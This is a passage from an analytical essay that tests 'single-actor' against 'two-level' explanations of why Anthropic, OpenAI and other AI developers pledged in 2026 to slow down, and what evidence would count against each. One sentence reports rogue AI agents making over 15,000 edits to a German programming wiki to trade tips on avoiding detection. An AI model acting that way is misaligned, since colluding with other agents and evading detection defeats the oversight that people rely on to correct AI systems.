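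The statements of September 2026 are harder to attribute. Altman promised to admit evaluators within hours of Amodei doing so, which looks like a response to a rival, and Berkowitz describes a nine-hour period in which the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace. The size of the companies' leads may also have mattered. Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead to slow down without losing the lead to China. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race, in which case it would gain if everybody slowed down and kept their places. This explains Amodei's position better than Altman's or Musk's, since they would have had more reason to catch up first.

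There was also pressure from inside the companies. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) places the essay in the context of the publicity over Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who supported him. But Altman wrote on the day of the essay that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so the discussions there probably began before Coxon resigned and before Amodei published the essay. They may instead have been prompted by the employees' July letter or the attack itself.

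Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and cited METR's investigation, published 17 days earlier. Nolan also describes an earlier episode in which rogue agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to exchange tips on avoiding detection. Such alarming events could have pushed several leaders towards the same position even if they had ignored their rivals and their staff. The speed of the agreement is therefore weak evidence for either model.

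A common shock does not explain why Zuckerberg reacted differently. On the single-actor model, he may have resisted a slowdown because Meta was behind and wanted to catch up. On the two-level model, he could refuse because he controls the company, and the employees who signed the July letter could not force him to change his mind. If Meta caught up and he still refused, the single-actor explanation would look weaker. If many of his researchers left and he then agreed, with Meta still behind, the two-level explanation would look stronger.

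Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to explain with a simple race model, because the company stopped before any rival had agreed to. A common shock does not obviously explain it either, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. If that opinion had spread before Amodei decided on the delay, the two-level model could explain his decision. But Amodei may have wanted the delay himself, in which case he would have made the same decision without any pressure.

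### What would count against the two-level account

The clearest evidence against the theory would be a costly pause that succeeded even though a group thought to hold a veto openly rejected it. Suppose Anthropic stopped pretraining for six months and most of its researchers publicly opposed the pause. If hardly any of them left and the company still finished its planned safety work, their supposed veto would have had no effect. A defender of the theory could reply that the researchers never had a veto, so a test would have to name the groups that hold one beforehand.

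Evidence that large changes inside a company made no difference to its pledges would also count against the theory. If Anthropic's pledges stayed the same after several founders left or the trust replaced most of the directors it elects, but weakened whenever a rival released a better model, there would be little reason to study the company's internal politics. The same would be true if companies with very different owners and staff all dropped a pledge within days of the same model release.

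Anthropic's January decision on whether to extend its delay will be an early chance to compare the models. If a rival releases a much stronger model in December and Anthropic resumes training on schedule, the single-actor model will explain the decision more simply. If rivals do nothing new and Anthropic shortens the delay after investors or senior researchers object, the two-level model will be the simpler explanation. The comparison would be less useful if another serious security breach occurred first, because all the companies might then slow down regardless of what their rivals, investors or staff wanted.
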